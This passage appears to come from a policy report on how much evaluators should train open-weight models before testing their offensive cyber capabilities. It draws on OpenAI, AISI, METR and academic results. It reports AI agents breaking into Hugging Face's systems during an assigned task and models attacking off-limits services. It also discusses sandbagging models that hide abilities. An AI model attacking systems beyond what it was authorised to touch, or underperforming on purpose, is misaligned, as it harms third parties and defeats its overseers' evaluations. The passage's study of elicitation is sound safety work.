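In one experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate successful trajectories from an early version of o3, but its score did not improve. They suspected that the trajectories were too unlike gpt-oss's own writing, so they had gpt-oss reword them before training, but that didn't help either. In another experiment, the model proposed several next commands at every step and chose the one it rated best, which helped only slightly.

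In the experiments on password-locked models, a few good demonstrations often restored an ability that researchers had hidden. Demonstrations from a stronger model did nothing for gpt-oss, which suggests that it really lacked the skill to solve the harder challenges. However, the demonstrations came from high-school and unrated challenges, so they may have been too easy to teach what the professional challenges required.

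The remaining option was to give the model more attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. This estimate is rough, and a caption in the same paper gives 50%, not 75%, as the score that would take hundreds of attempts.

Extrapolating a score to hundreds of attempts is risky because the result depends on the hardest tasks, about which a few attempts reveal almost nothing. Suppose that attempts are independent and that a model solves half the challenges in a test 20% of the time. It might solve the other half 0.2% of the time, or it might be unable to solve them at all:

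| Attempts per challenge | Score if the hard half succeeds 0.2% of the time | Score if the hard half is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 48% | 47% |
| 367 | 76% | 50% |

An evaluator could not tell the two cases apart after 12 attempts, but after 367 their scores differ by 26 points. In the second case, the score would never rise above 50%, however many attempts were made.

Wallace and colleagues think well-funded attackers could make hundreds of attempts to find vulnerabilities in open-source code. But they think needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

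### Longer runs and better tools

For targets that an attacker can reset, extra computing time is a serious alternative to training, and more so since OpenAI's experiment. According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed results until November 2025. Before then, models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so a longer run mostly cost more money. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

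In their joint experiments, AISI and Irregular compared models released that month with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each one exchange between the model and the computer. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so the model could continue after filling its working memory. Allowing more tokens or turns raised the scores of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more.

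AISI thinks the models themselves account for part of this difference, because models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts. It could not say precisely how much was due to the model and how much to the scaffold, and the samples were too small to estimate the success rates exactly.

In the gpt-oss experiment, OpenAI found that extra computation at each step barely helped a model from before November 2025. These results make that finding look dated. The same test on a current model might show a much larger effect, though choosing between several commands at each step is different from letting the model work for longer.

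AISI's figures also give a rough estimate of how many extra tokens a training gain is worth. In its illustrative example, a rise from 5% to 30% took 25 times the token budget, which is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, an attacker could match a training gain of 10 points by giving the original model about 3.6 times as many tokens, while a gain of 30 points would take almost 48 times as many. Longer runs are therefore a practical substitute for small training gains, but much less so for large ones.

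Irregular has proposed comparing budgets by their cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget per attempt grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed. Later it rises because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is stuck on a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker who cares about money would limit each attempt to the budget with the lowest cost per success.

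The same measure shows when training would pay for itself. Suppose an attempt costs $10, about the average for AISI's longest runs, and the original model succeeds 20% of the time. Each success then costs $50. If training raises the success rate to 30%, each success costs about $33, a saving of about $17. An attacker who spent $1 million on training, the bottom of the range OpenAI assumed, would need 60,000 successes to recover the money. An attacker with only a few targets would spend less by making more attempts with the original model.

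The calculation doesn't apply to targets that allow only one attempt, or to tasks that the original model can't do at all. For those, even an expensive training run might be worthwhile.

It's also unclear how far the gains from longer runs extend. Results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, suggest that these gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks. AISI cites this as a reason not to assume that its own findings apply outside hacking.

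Better tools can also raise scores without training. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* compared ten models from seven companies on 200 CTF challenges. Switching from an ordinary Linux system to Kali Linux, a version made for security testing, with more than 100 security tools installed, raised scores by 9.5 percentage points. That is more than double the largest gain from any extra method OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. However, the two results come from different models and tests, and gpt-oss might have gained less from the switch because OpenAI had already given it some security tools.

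An attacker can combine all these methods, so an evaluator estimating the upper limit should not treat them as alternatives. But the gains may not simply add up. If training mainly teaches a model to find quickly what it would have found slowly, the gain from training will shrink as the budget grows. The gain will remain if training teaches the model something new. An evaluator can check this by testing the model with and without the training at several budgets.

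### Whether the gpt-oss result applies to other models

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training tasks were few and uneven, with good coverage of cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker). Their scaffold was simple, while other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task to other copies of the model. They also name specialised security software and teams of different models as possible improvements.

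Most of these limits would apply to any similar study, but in this one OpenAI was also retraining its own model. The company had already used its methods extensively on gpt-oss, so the experiment measured what a second round of similar training could add. A model whose developer had done less of this work might gain more. If so, the result would apply only to open-weight models from developers with strong agent training.

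The age of the model matters too. In August 2025, even o3 scored zero on OpenAI's ranges without hints, so an attacker training gpt-oss on them would have had almost no completed attacks to reward. Models have since become much better at long attacks. AISI built its Zero Energy range with stronger security than its earlier ranges and did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two general-purpose OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

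These models are not open-weight, but open-weight models have followed fairly closely. AISI judged the hacking ability of DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

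A newer open-weight model would probably succeed more often at the start of training, which would give reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. But its developer would probably have trained it more thoroughly as an agent, so further training would have less to add. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, and an experiment on gpt-oss can't settle the question.

Hacking scores have risen quickly without any help from attackers. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. A harder test, FrontierCyber, uses real systems, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* contrasts it with tests that rely on planted or already documented vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the test's 226 challenges (38%), compared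 with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are general-purpose models.

Such jumps support the idea that hacking ability comes largely from a model's general ability. They don't prove it, because a "general-purpose" model may have had a lot of security training. MiMo-V2.6, for example, is a general model, but its training included bug-triggering tasks. If other developers do the same, attackers may find little left to unlock because the models will already have had much of the training an attacker would add.

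### OpenAI's specialised security models

OpenAI's cybersecurity models provide a newer test of the argument. The company released four of them in 2026, each available only to approved users. Published results compare the last three with general models of the same generation, and the differences in score give some idea of what further training can add to a strong, recent model.

The clearest evidence that further training can add hacking ability comes from GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on three tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, ExploitGym whether it can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and SEC-bench Pro whether it can find and demonstrate vulnerabilities in complex software.

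| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in percentage points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 21% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 | 18% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 18% |

The gain on ExploitGym is more than three times the gain on CyberGym in percentage points, but the specialised model removes about a fifth of the general model's failures in each of the three comparisons. The small CyberGym gain partly reflects how few tasks GPT-5.5 was still failing, so it doesn't by itself show that the model had almost nothing left to unlock.

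It isn't clear how much of the improvement was new skill. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more capable and more permissive, meaning it refuses less, so some of the extra successes could be on tasks that GPT-5.5 refused. The published comparison uses the ordinary GPT-5.5 as its baseline. OpenAI's earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber would have been a better baseline for measuring skill, because it was designed mainly to reduce refusals.

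The next model produced more mixed results. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built it:

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks (ExploitGym) | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them | GPT-5.6 Sol |
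| Attacking V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with more defences switched on (ExploitBench) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI thinks the specialised model did worse at writing reports because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. On ExploitBench, the general model did better at the standard limit of 300 turns because it used its tokens more efficiently. When OpenAI raised the limit to 600, the gap shrank. Comparing the models at only one limit would therefore have given a misleading picture of what the training had done.

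The training had a much larger effect on willingness than on skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of requests for help with advanced attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. When OpenAI removed the separate filters that block risky requests, Sol still completed only 2.0%. These figures don't show how often Sol refused in the four skill tests.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had become more skilled at some of the specialised tasks it was directly trained for, but not by enough to change its risk level. Both models reached the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework but not "Critical", the level above it.

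In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI rates both models Critical and says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks. But Irregular, which also tested both models, judged them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

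Irregular's result is weaker evidence than it first appears that a top general model has little left to gain, because OpenAI was not trying to make the most dangerous model it could. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI wanted the new model to attack only the targets its user had authorised.

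To check this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. An attacker would have no reason to teach a model this restraint. The restraint might also lower the model's score on a test where the easiest solution goes through a system that the instructions don't clearly include.

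GPT-6 Cyber's results are therefore weak evidence about the maximum skill that training could produce. "Comparable" also understates the importance of the exception Irregular found, because long tasks with many steps are closer to real attacks than single puzzles are. In 2025, gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero on tasks of this kind. If specialised training now helps most with them, an evaluator who measures its effect only on short challenges could miss the most important part of the gain.

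## The case for matching the training to the attacker and the release

OpenAI could train GPT-6 Cyber because it has the weights of GPT-6 Astra. An outsider who wants to misuse GPT-6 Astra can use only prompts, tools and repeated attempts. This difference suggests that evaluators should train a model about as much as an attacker plausibly could, which is a middle position between training every model and training none.

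OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that defines the company's "High" and "Critical" thresholds, takes this approach. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, and it adjusts its effort to the access that attacker would have. For example, it would fine-tune a model in testing if it planned to release the weights.

An attacker's ceiling, the best success rate they could realistically achieve, depends on their access. For an attacker with fixed skills and enough computing power, more access can only leave the ceiling where it is or raise it:

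ceiling with prompts only ≤ ceiling with a fine-tuning service ≤ ceiling with the weights

The same model can therefore fall on different sides of a danger threshold depending on how it is released. Suppose a company treats 50% on some test as dangerous, and its model scores 42% with prompting and 55% after training. Outsiders stay below the threshold if the company keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, but they can cross it if the company publishes the weights.

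### Four kinds of access

| Access | Who could train the model | Training that would match them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, no fine-tuning | Only the developer | None for skill, but perhaps anti-refusal training |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | Customers, within the limits of the service | Whatever the service allows |
| Open weights | Anyone with the money and expertise, now or later | A serious capability training run |
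| Stolen weights | The thieves, and anyone they share the weights with | A run by a skilled and well-funded group |

Even for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, testing the released version may not be enough. OpenAI asks for a version that almost never refuses the test tasks, which may mean building a separate variant of the model through anti-refusal training rather than capability training.

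An evaluator might also train a closed model because it could be sandbagging, a reason that applies no matter who can access the weights. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. The experiments on models with hidden abilities suggest that training on the kind of task being tested is a good way to overcome sandbagging.

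With a fine-tuning service, a customer sends examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers. The developer chooses which training methods to offer, and it can screen the examples and close accounts. An evaluator can match the attacker by using the service under the same limits as a customer. If the service only offers supervised fine-tuning on a modest number of examples, a million-dollar reinforcement learning run would measure hacking ability that no attacker could get through the service. An attacker with little money can also do more with a service than with a copy of the weights, because the developer supplies the hardware.

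Opening such a service can make earlier test results obsolete. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes to an existing model that can require a new assessment.

Open weights are harder to plan for because the release is permanent, so the possible attackers include people who will have better training methods and cheaper hardware in a few years. A skilled group can also retrain a model and publish the result, which a criminal who knows nothing about training can then download. The evaluator therefore has to match the most capable group that might share a retrained version, not the typical criminal.

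The size of the newest models limits who can retrain them. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Retraining it would take far more than the eight hours on one chip that Wei and colleagues gave their attacker.

Someone who steals weights has the same technical access as someone who downloads them, but is probably more skilled and better funded, because theft requires taking files from a well-guarded company. Such an attacker could probably manage a serious training run, so matching them means training the model hard, even if theft is unlikely.

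A company has a practical reason to consider theft before it tests a model, because the result can affect how well it protects the weights. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High needs stronger security controls. In the invented example above, a company that relied on the prompted score of 42% would place the model below its threshold and might protect the weights less. A thief could then train the stolen model to 55%. A trained score would have justified the stronger protection, even though the company never meant to release the weights. If training rarely adds much, though, few models would change category, and a company could instead protect all its strongest models well.

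### What the frameworks require and what they permit

OpenAI's framework makes fine-tuning part of the expected effort when the company plans to release weights. For other models, it permits capability training but doesn't specifically call for it. It also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and methods keep improving. This applies to scores obtained through training as much as to those obtained through prompting.

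The same document contains a more relaxed view of fine-tuning. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly. That rule is sensible for the small changes developers routinely make, but it would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do by training a model specifically to hack.

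The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists fine-tuning, together with prompt engineering and tools, as a typical way to get the best performance on CTF challenges. This describes common practice among developers and does not oblige them to train. The Forum also notes that nobody has standardised these methods, which makes it hard to compare results from different companies. If one company trained its model on hacking tasks and another only wrote better prompts, the gap between their scores would partly reflect the difference in effort.

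The thresholds usually don't specify an amount of training. Anthropic's, as the Forum quoted it in early 2026, covers a model that can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. An evaluator could test either a prompted or a trained model against such a threshold and get different answers.

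Most thresholds also concern attackers less skilled than those who would do the training. The Forum found that company frameworks focus mainly on help for people with little skill, and generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its highest level includes a model that enables an expert, well-resourced attacker to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. A low-skilled attacker is unlikely to run reinforcement learning on a large model, so a company that considers only such attackers could conclude that it doesn't need to include this training in its tests. For an open-weight model, that conclusion would be wrong if someone more skilled published a retrained version.

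In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said some of its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires.

A company can change the parts of its policy that the law doesn't require, and OpenAI is revising its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, promised changes after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. By September, OpenAI had designated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity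 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The safeguards OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and they don't settle how hard an evaluator should train a model before testing it.

### METR's review of OpenAI's training method

In its experiment on gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to match the training to the attacker, and METR reviewed the method before the release. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trained version of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. They did not train gpt-oss themselves. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain.

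METR made 17 recommendations, of which it classed 6 as highly urgent. In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI stated that it had adopted 9 of the 17. The figures in METR's own table add up to 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

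METR judged that OpenAI had partially addressed one more recommendation, about its criteria for High. Counting it would bring the total to 9, although METR doesn't give this as the explanation.

OpenAI followed most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the advice on additional tests. This matters for hacking because OpenAI's cyber ranges were too hard to show small improvements.

The urgent recommendations were also more useful for biology than for hacking. In two of them, METR asked for changes to the biology test ProtocolQA or to the data for training on similar tasks. In another, it asked OpenAI to show how scores in both biology and hacking changed with more computing power during the test. METR counted this one as implemented, although OpenAI had published such results for only one test. METR also asked OpenAI to define the attacker's computing power, expertise and data,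 and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. An evaluator needs both pieces of information to decide what kind of training would match an attacker.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for classifying a model as High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a trained model that stayed below High did so narrowly or by a wide margin. METR would prefer companies to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that they could update them regularly, as long as they share the new ones with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

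OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the attacker it had defined, even if they might increase the model's dangerous abilities by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. A security company could do the same with a model for finding vulnerabilities, without any bad intentions, and attackers could start their own training from the improved version. When a model's weights are open, a test that leaves out such companies may miss the strongest training the model will receive.

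METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, but it says its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that outsiders improved the method, but weaker evidence that the final result was right, because METR did not repeat the training or see the thresholds.

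### Comparing a new model with those already available

A high score after training doesn't prove that releasing a model would make the world more dangerous. Attackers may already be able to get the same ability from another model. This is the marginal-risk argument, and it replaces the trained score with a difference:

marginal gain = ceiling of the new model − highest ceiling among models already available

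The ceilings for the new model and the existing models should assume an attacker with the same budget and skills. Suppose a new model scores 40% as released and 47% after training, while the best existing model scores 35% and 45%. The release adds 2 points to what this attacker can do. An evaluator who trained only the new model would compare 47% with 35% and report 12 points. One who trained only the existing model would compare 40% with 45% and conclude that the release added nothing. An evaluator who accepts the marginal-risk argument therefore has to train the older models too.

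The answer can also depend on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several open-weight models on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, which uses real, publicly listed vulnerabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss, but 40.0% on Cybench, compared with 49.5% for gpt-oss. Judged by what it added to gpt-oss, K2 Thinking was a gain of about 8 points on CVE-Bench and a loss of more than 9 on Cybench.

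OpenAI's framework makes a limited allowance for marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is difficult to meet with an open-weight release, since anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

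The weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose companies accept any release that adds no more than 5 points to the best available score, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Starting from 20%, six releases could take the score to 50%, and ten could take it to 70%. Every release would pass the rule, even if everyone agreed at the start that 50% was dangerous.

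A fixed baseline or an absolute threshold avoids this. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools that existed in 2021. Its cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of other models' abilities. Amazon's cyber threshold, as quoted by the Forum, concerns help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include earlier open-weight models, the baseline rises with every release.

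Small steps may still be safer than one large jump, because defenders can adapt between them. Nathan Lambert defends a version of this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, cyberattacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. As evidence, he wrote that he saw little public sign that much had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he considers to have reached Mythos Preview's level.

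A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he wrote that he was nervous about it, that he was no cybersecurity expert, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the disruption ahead. One quiet month is also a short test of a model that people can keep and retrain indefinitely. The early attacks may come from people using the model more or less as released, while those who want to train it first need more time.

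### How government institutes tested open-weight models in 2026

The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which it found to be the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks that test particular skills, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each also had ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

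| Open-weight model and test | Closed models for comparison | Lag behind them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, particular skills | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, "The Last Ones" | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, particular skills | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than single tasks. AISI also can't tell from these results whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

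AISI did no special elicitation or optimisation for these models, so the results show what they could do largely as released. AISI says its setup probably underestimates their maximum ability slightly.

Comparing models at equal token budgets also ignores their difference in price. At the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which would help on any task that the DeepSeek model sometimes solves.

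UK AISI and CAISI ran the next test jointly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
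| Vulnerabilities in ExploitBench for which the model could run code of its choice (of 41) | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the whole range in one of its ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards a working attack, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

The institutes switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum ability, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These facts concern whether the models would attempt attacks, but the assessment describes no training to increase Kimi K3's skill. Its results are therefore a lower bound on what someone who can retrain the model could achieve with it.

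In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results for Moonshot's next model on three new ranges with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The lag was therefore about four months to the model's release and five to the release of its weights, which an attacker needs in order to retrain it.

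If institutes test open-weight models without training them, they probably overestimate the lag for the most capable attackers. If the best closed models improve by 5 percentage points a month on some test, and an attacker can add 10 points to an open-weight model by training it, the model reaches a given level two months sooner. A lag of 4 to 7 months becomes 2 to 5. If training adds only 2 points, the difference is less than two weeks, and AISI's word "slightly" is about right. OpenAI's small gains on gpt-oss would support the smaller correction, if they apply to newer models.

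Moonshot AI's work shows that more training can change a model considerably within a few months. The company describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. The institutes tested the two models on different ranges, so their results don't show how much the extra training helped. Moonshot also had its own data and software, and most attackers could not match its effort. A rival AI company might be able to, and OpenAI left this kind of well-resourced group out of METR's review.

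Kimi K3.1 Pro is a particularly good candidate for a test with training because Moonshot tried to make it worse at hacking. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Someone with the weights could train it on the kind of material Moonshot left out, and a test of the released version can't show how much that would help. An evaluator could find out by training a copy on hacking tasks and comparing it with the original on held-out tasks.

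## How far training has raised the scores of open-weight models

Researchers have made similar before-and-after comparisons with several other open-weight models and report gains of zero to 80 percentage points. On established tests, most gains are between 5 and 30 points. OpenAI's training, by contrast, improved gpt-oss only slightly.

The size of the gain is the first thing that supporters and sceptics of training disagree about.

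### Imitating solutions to CTF challenges

The broadest comparison is *Cyber-Zero* (2025), by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Monash University and Amazon. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models to imitate 9,464 synthetic trajectories of CTF challenges. One language model played the hacker and another imitated the computer's replies, so none of the commands ran on a real machine. The researchers excluded from the training data any competitions that appeared in their tests.

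They tested every model before and after training with the same scaffold, allowing one attempt per challenge and up to 40 exchanges with the computer. The tests included 91 challenges from InterCode CTF (high-school level), 192 from NYU CTF (university level) and the 40 in Cybench (professional level).

The best result came from Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training raised its score from 65.9% to 82.4% on InterCode CTF, from 4.7% to 13.5% on NYU CTF and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. Across the three benchmarks, it solved 108 of the 323 challenges, up from 71. Of the 37 extra successes, 15 were at high-school level, 17 at university level and 5 at professional level.

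The Cybench result is the least certain of the three, because it reflects a rise from only 2 solved challenges to 7. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference, more than half of the 12.5-point gain. The NYU CTF gain is smaller, at 8.8 points, but about three times its standard error.

In a separate set of runs on NYU CTF, Zhuo and colleagues gave the original and trained versions of Qwen3-14B up to five tries at each challenge. The original solved 2.0% of challenges with one try and 3.0% with two, while the trained version solved 7.7% and 9.6%. The trained version stayed ahead at every number of tries.

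The same group then trained models on a much smaller set of examples from real runs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models attempt challenges on isolated computers and kept only the attempts that captured the flag, which left 486 trajectories from 274 challenges. Training on these raised Qwen3-32B's score across the three tests from 22.0% to 31.9%, compared with 33.4% for Cyber-Zero. That is 87% of Cyber-Zero's gain from about a twentieth of the data. For the 8B and 14B models, the figure was about 60%.

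Some of the CTF-Dojo gains may come from extra attempts. Zhuo and colleagues write that they sampled three attempts per challenge, but their scores for the untrained models are identical to the single-attempt scores in *Cyber-Zero*. If they counted a challenge as solved when any of a trained model's three attempts succeeded, the trained models had more chances than the untrained ones.

In both experiments, the examples came from larger models, which sometimes had hints, so the gains don't show how far a model could improve from its own attempts alone.

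### Learning by trial and error

The largest gain, 80 percentage points, comes from reinforcement learning on cryptography puzzles. For *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) wrote a program that generates such puzzles. They produced 5,000 for training and checked another 50 by hand for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on only the easy puzzles because it solved harder ones too rarely to learn from them. With eight tries per puzzle, the original model solved 10%. Two versions that received hints during some or all of their training solved 90%, and a version trained without hints solved 88%.

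The starting score is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 35% instead of 10%. This might be because the 10% covers all 50 test puzzles, while the text describes the trained scores as results on the easy ones. If 35% is the right baseline, the largest gain is 55 points.

Allowing eight tries also makes the improvement look larger. During training, the success rate of individual tries rose from about 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points. If tries were independent, the same improvement would raise the chance of at least one success in eight from 57% to 94%, a gain of 37 points. The trained models were still unreliable. Even the most consistent one, trained without hints, succeeded in at least five of its eight tries on only 24% of the test puzzles, up from 2% for the original model.

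On picoCTF, a separate set of 120 challenges covering several kinds of hacking, different versions of the training raised the score by 1 to 11 points. The possible gain was limited because 95 of the challenges came with files that the agent could not yet handle efficiently.

In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to find flags hidden with features of Unix-type operating systems. They tested it on 225 tasks built from 15 hiding techniques that they had kept out of training. The original model solved 11.6% of the tasks. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 27.6%, and a short stage of imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 43.6%.

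On InterCode CTF, the order was reversed. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone improved from 23% to 32%, while the one trained by imitation first stayed at 23%. If an evaluator had run only one of these tests, the choice of test would have determined which training method looked better. Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. With 100 challenges, the standard error of the 9-point gain is about 6 points if the samples are independent.

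Other work trains models for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on more than 500 expert walkthroughs and the second on InterCode CTF. The trained model scored 15.0% on Cybench and 24.2% on AutoPenBench, a penetration-testing benchmark, where it came second only to Gemini 2.5 Flash. That ranking doesn't show how much the training helped, which depends on the same model's score before training.

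### Finding and repairing flaws in real software

CTF challenges are artificial, but training has also greatly improved a large, recent model's performance on flaws in real programs. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to imitate successful trajectories of security work. Its score on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Both versions had the same scaffold, tools, instructions and one-hour time limit.

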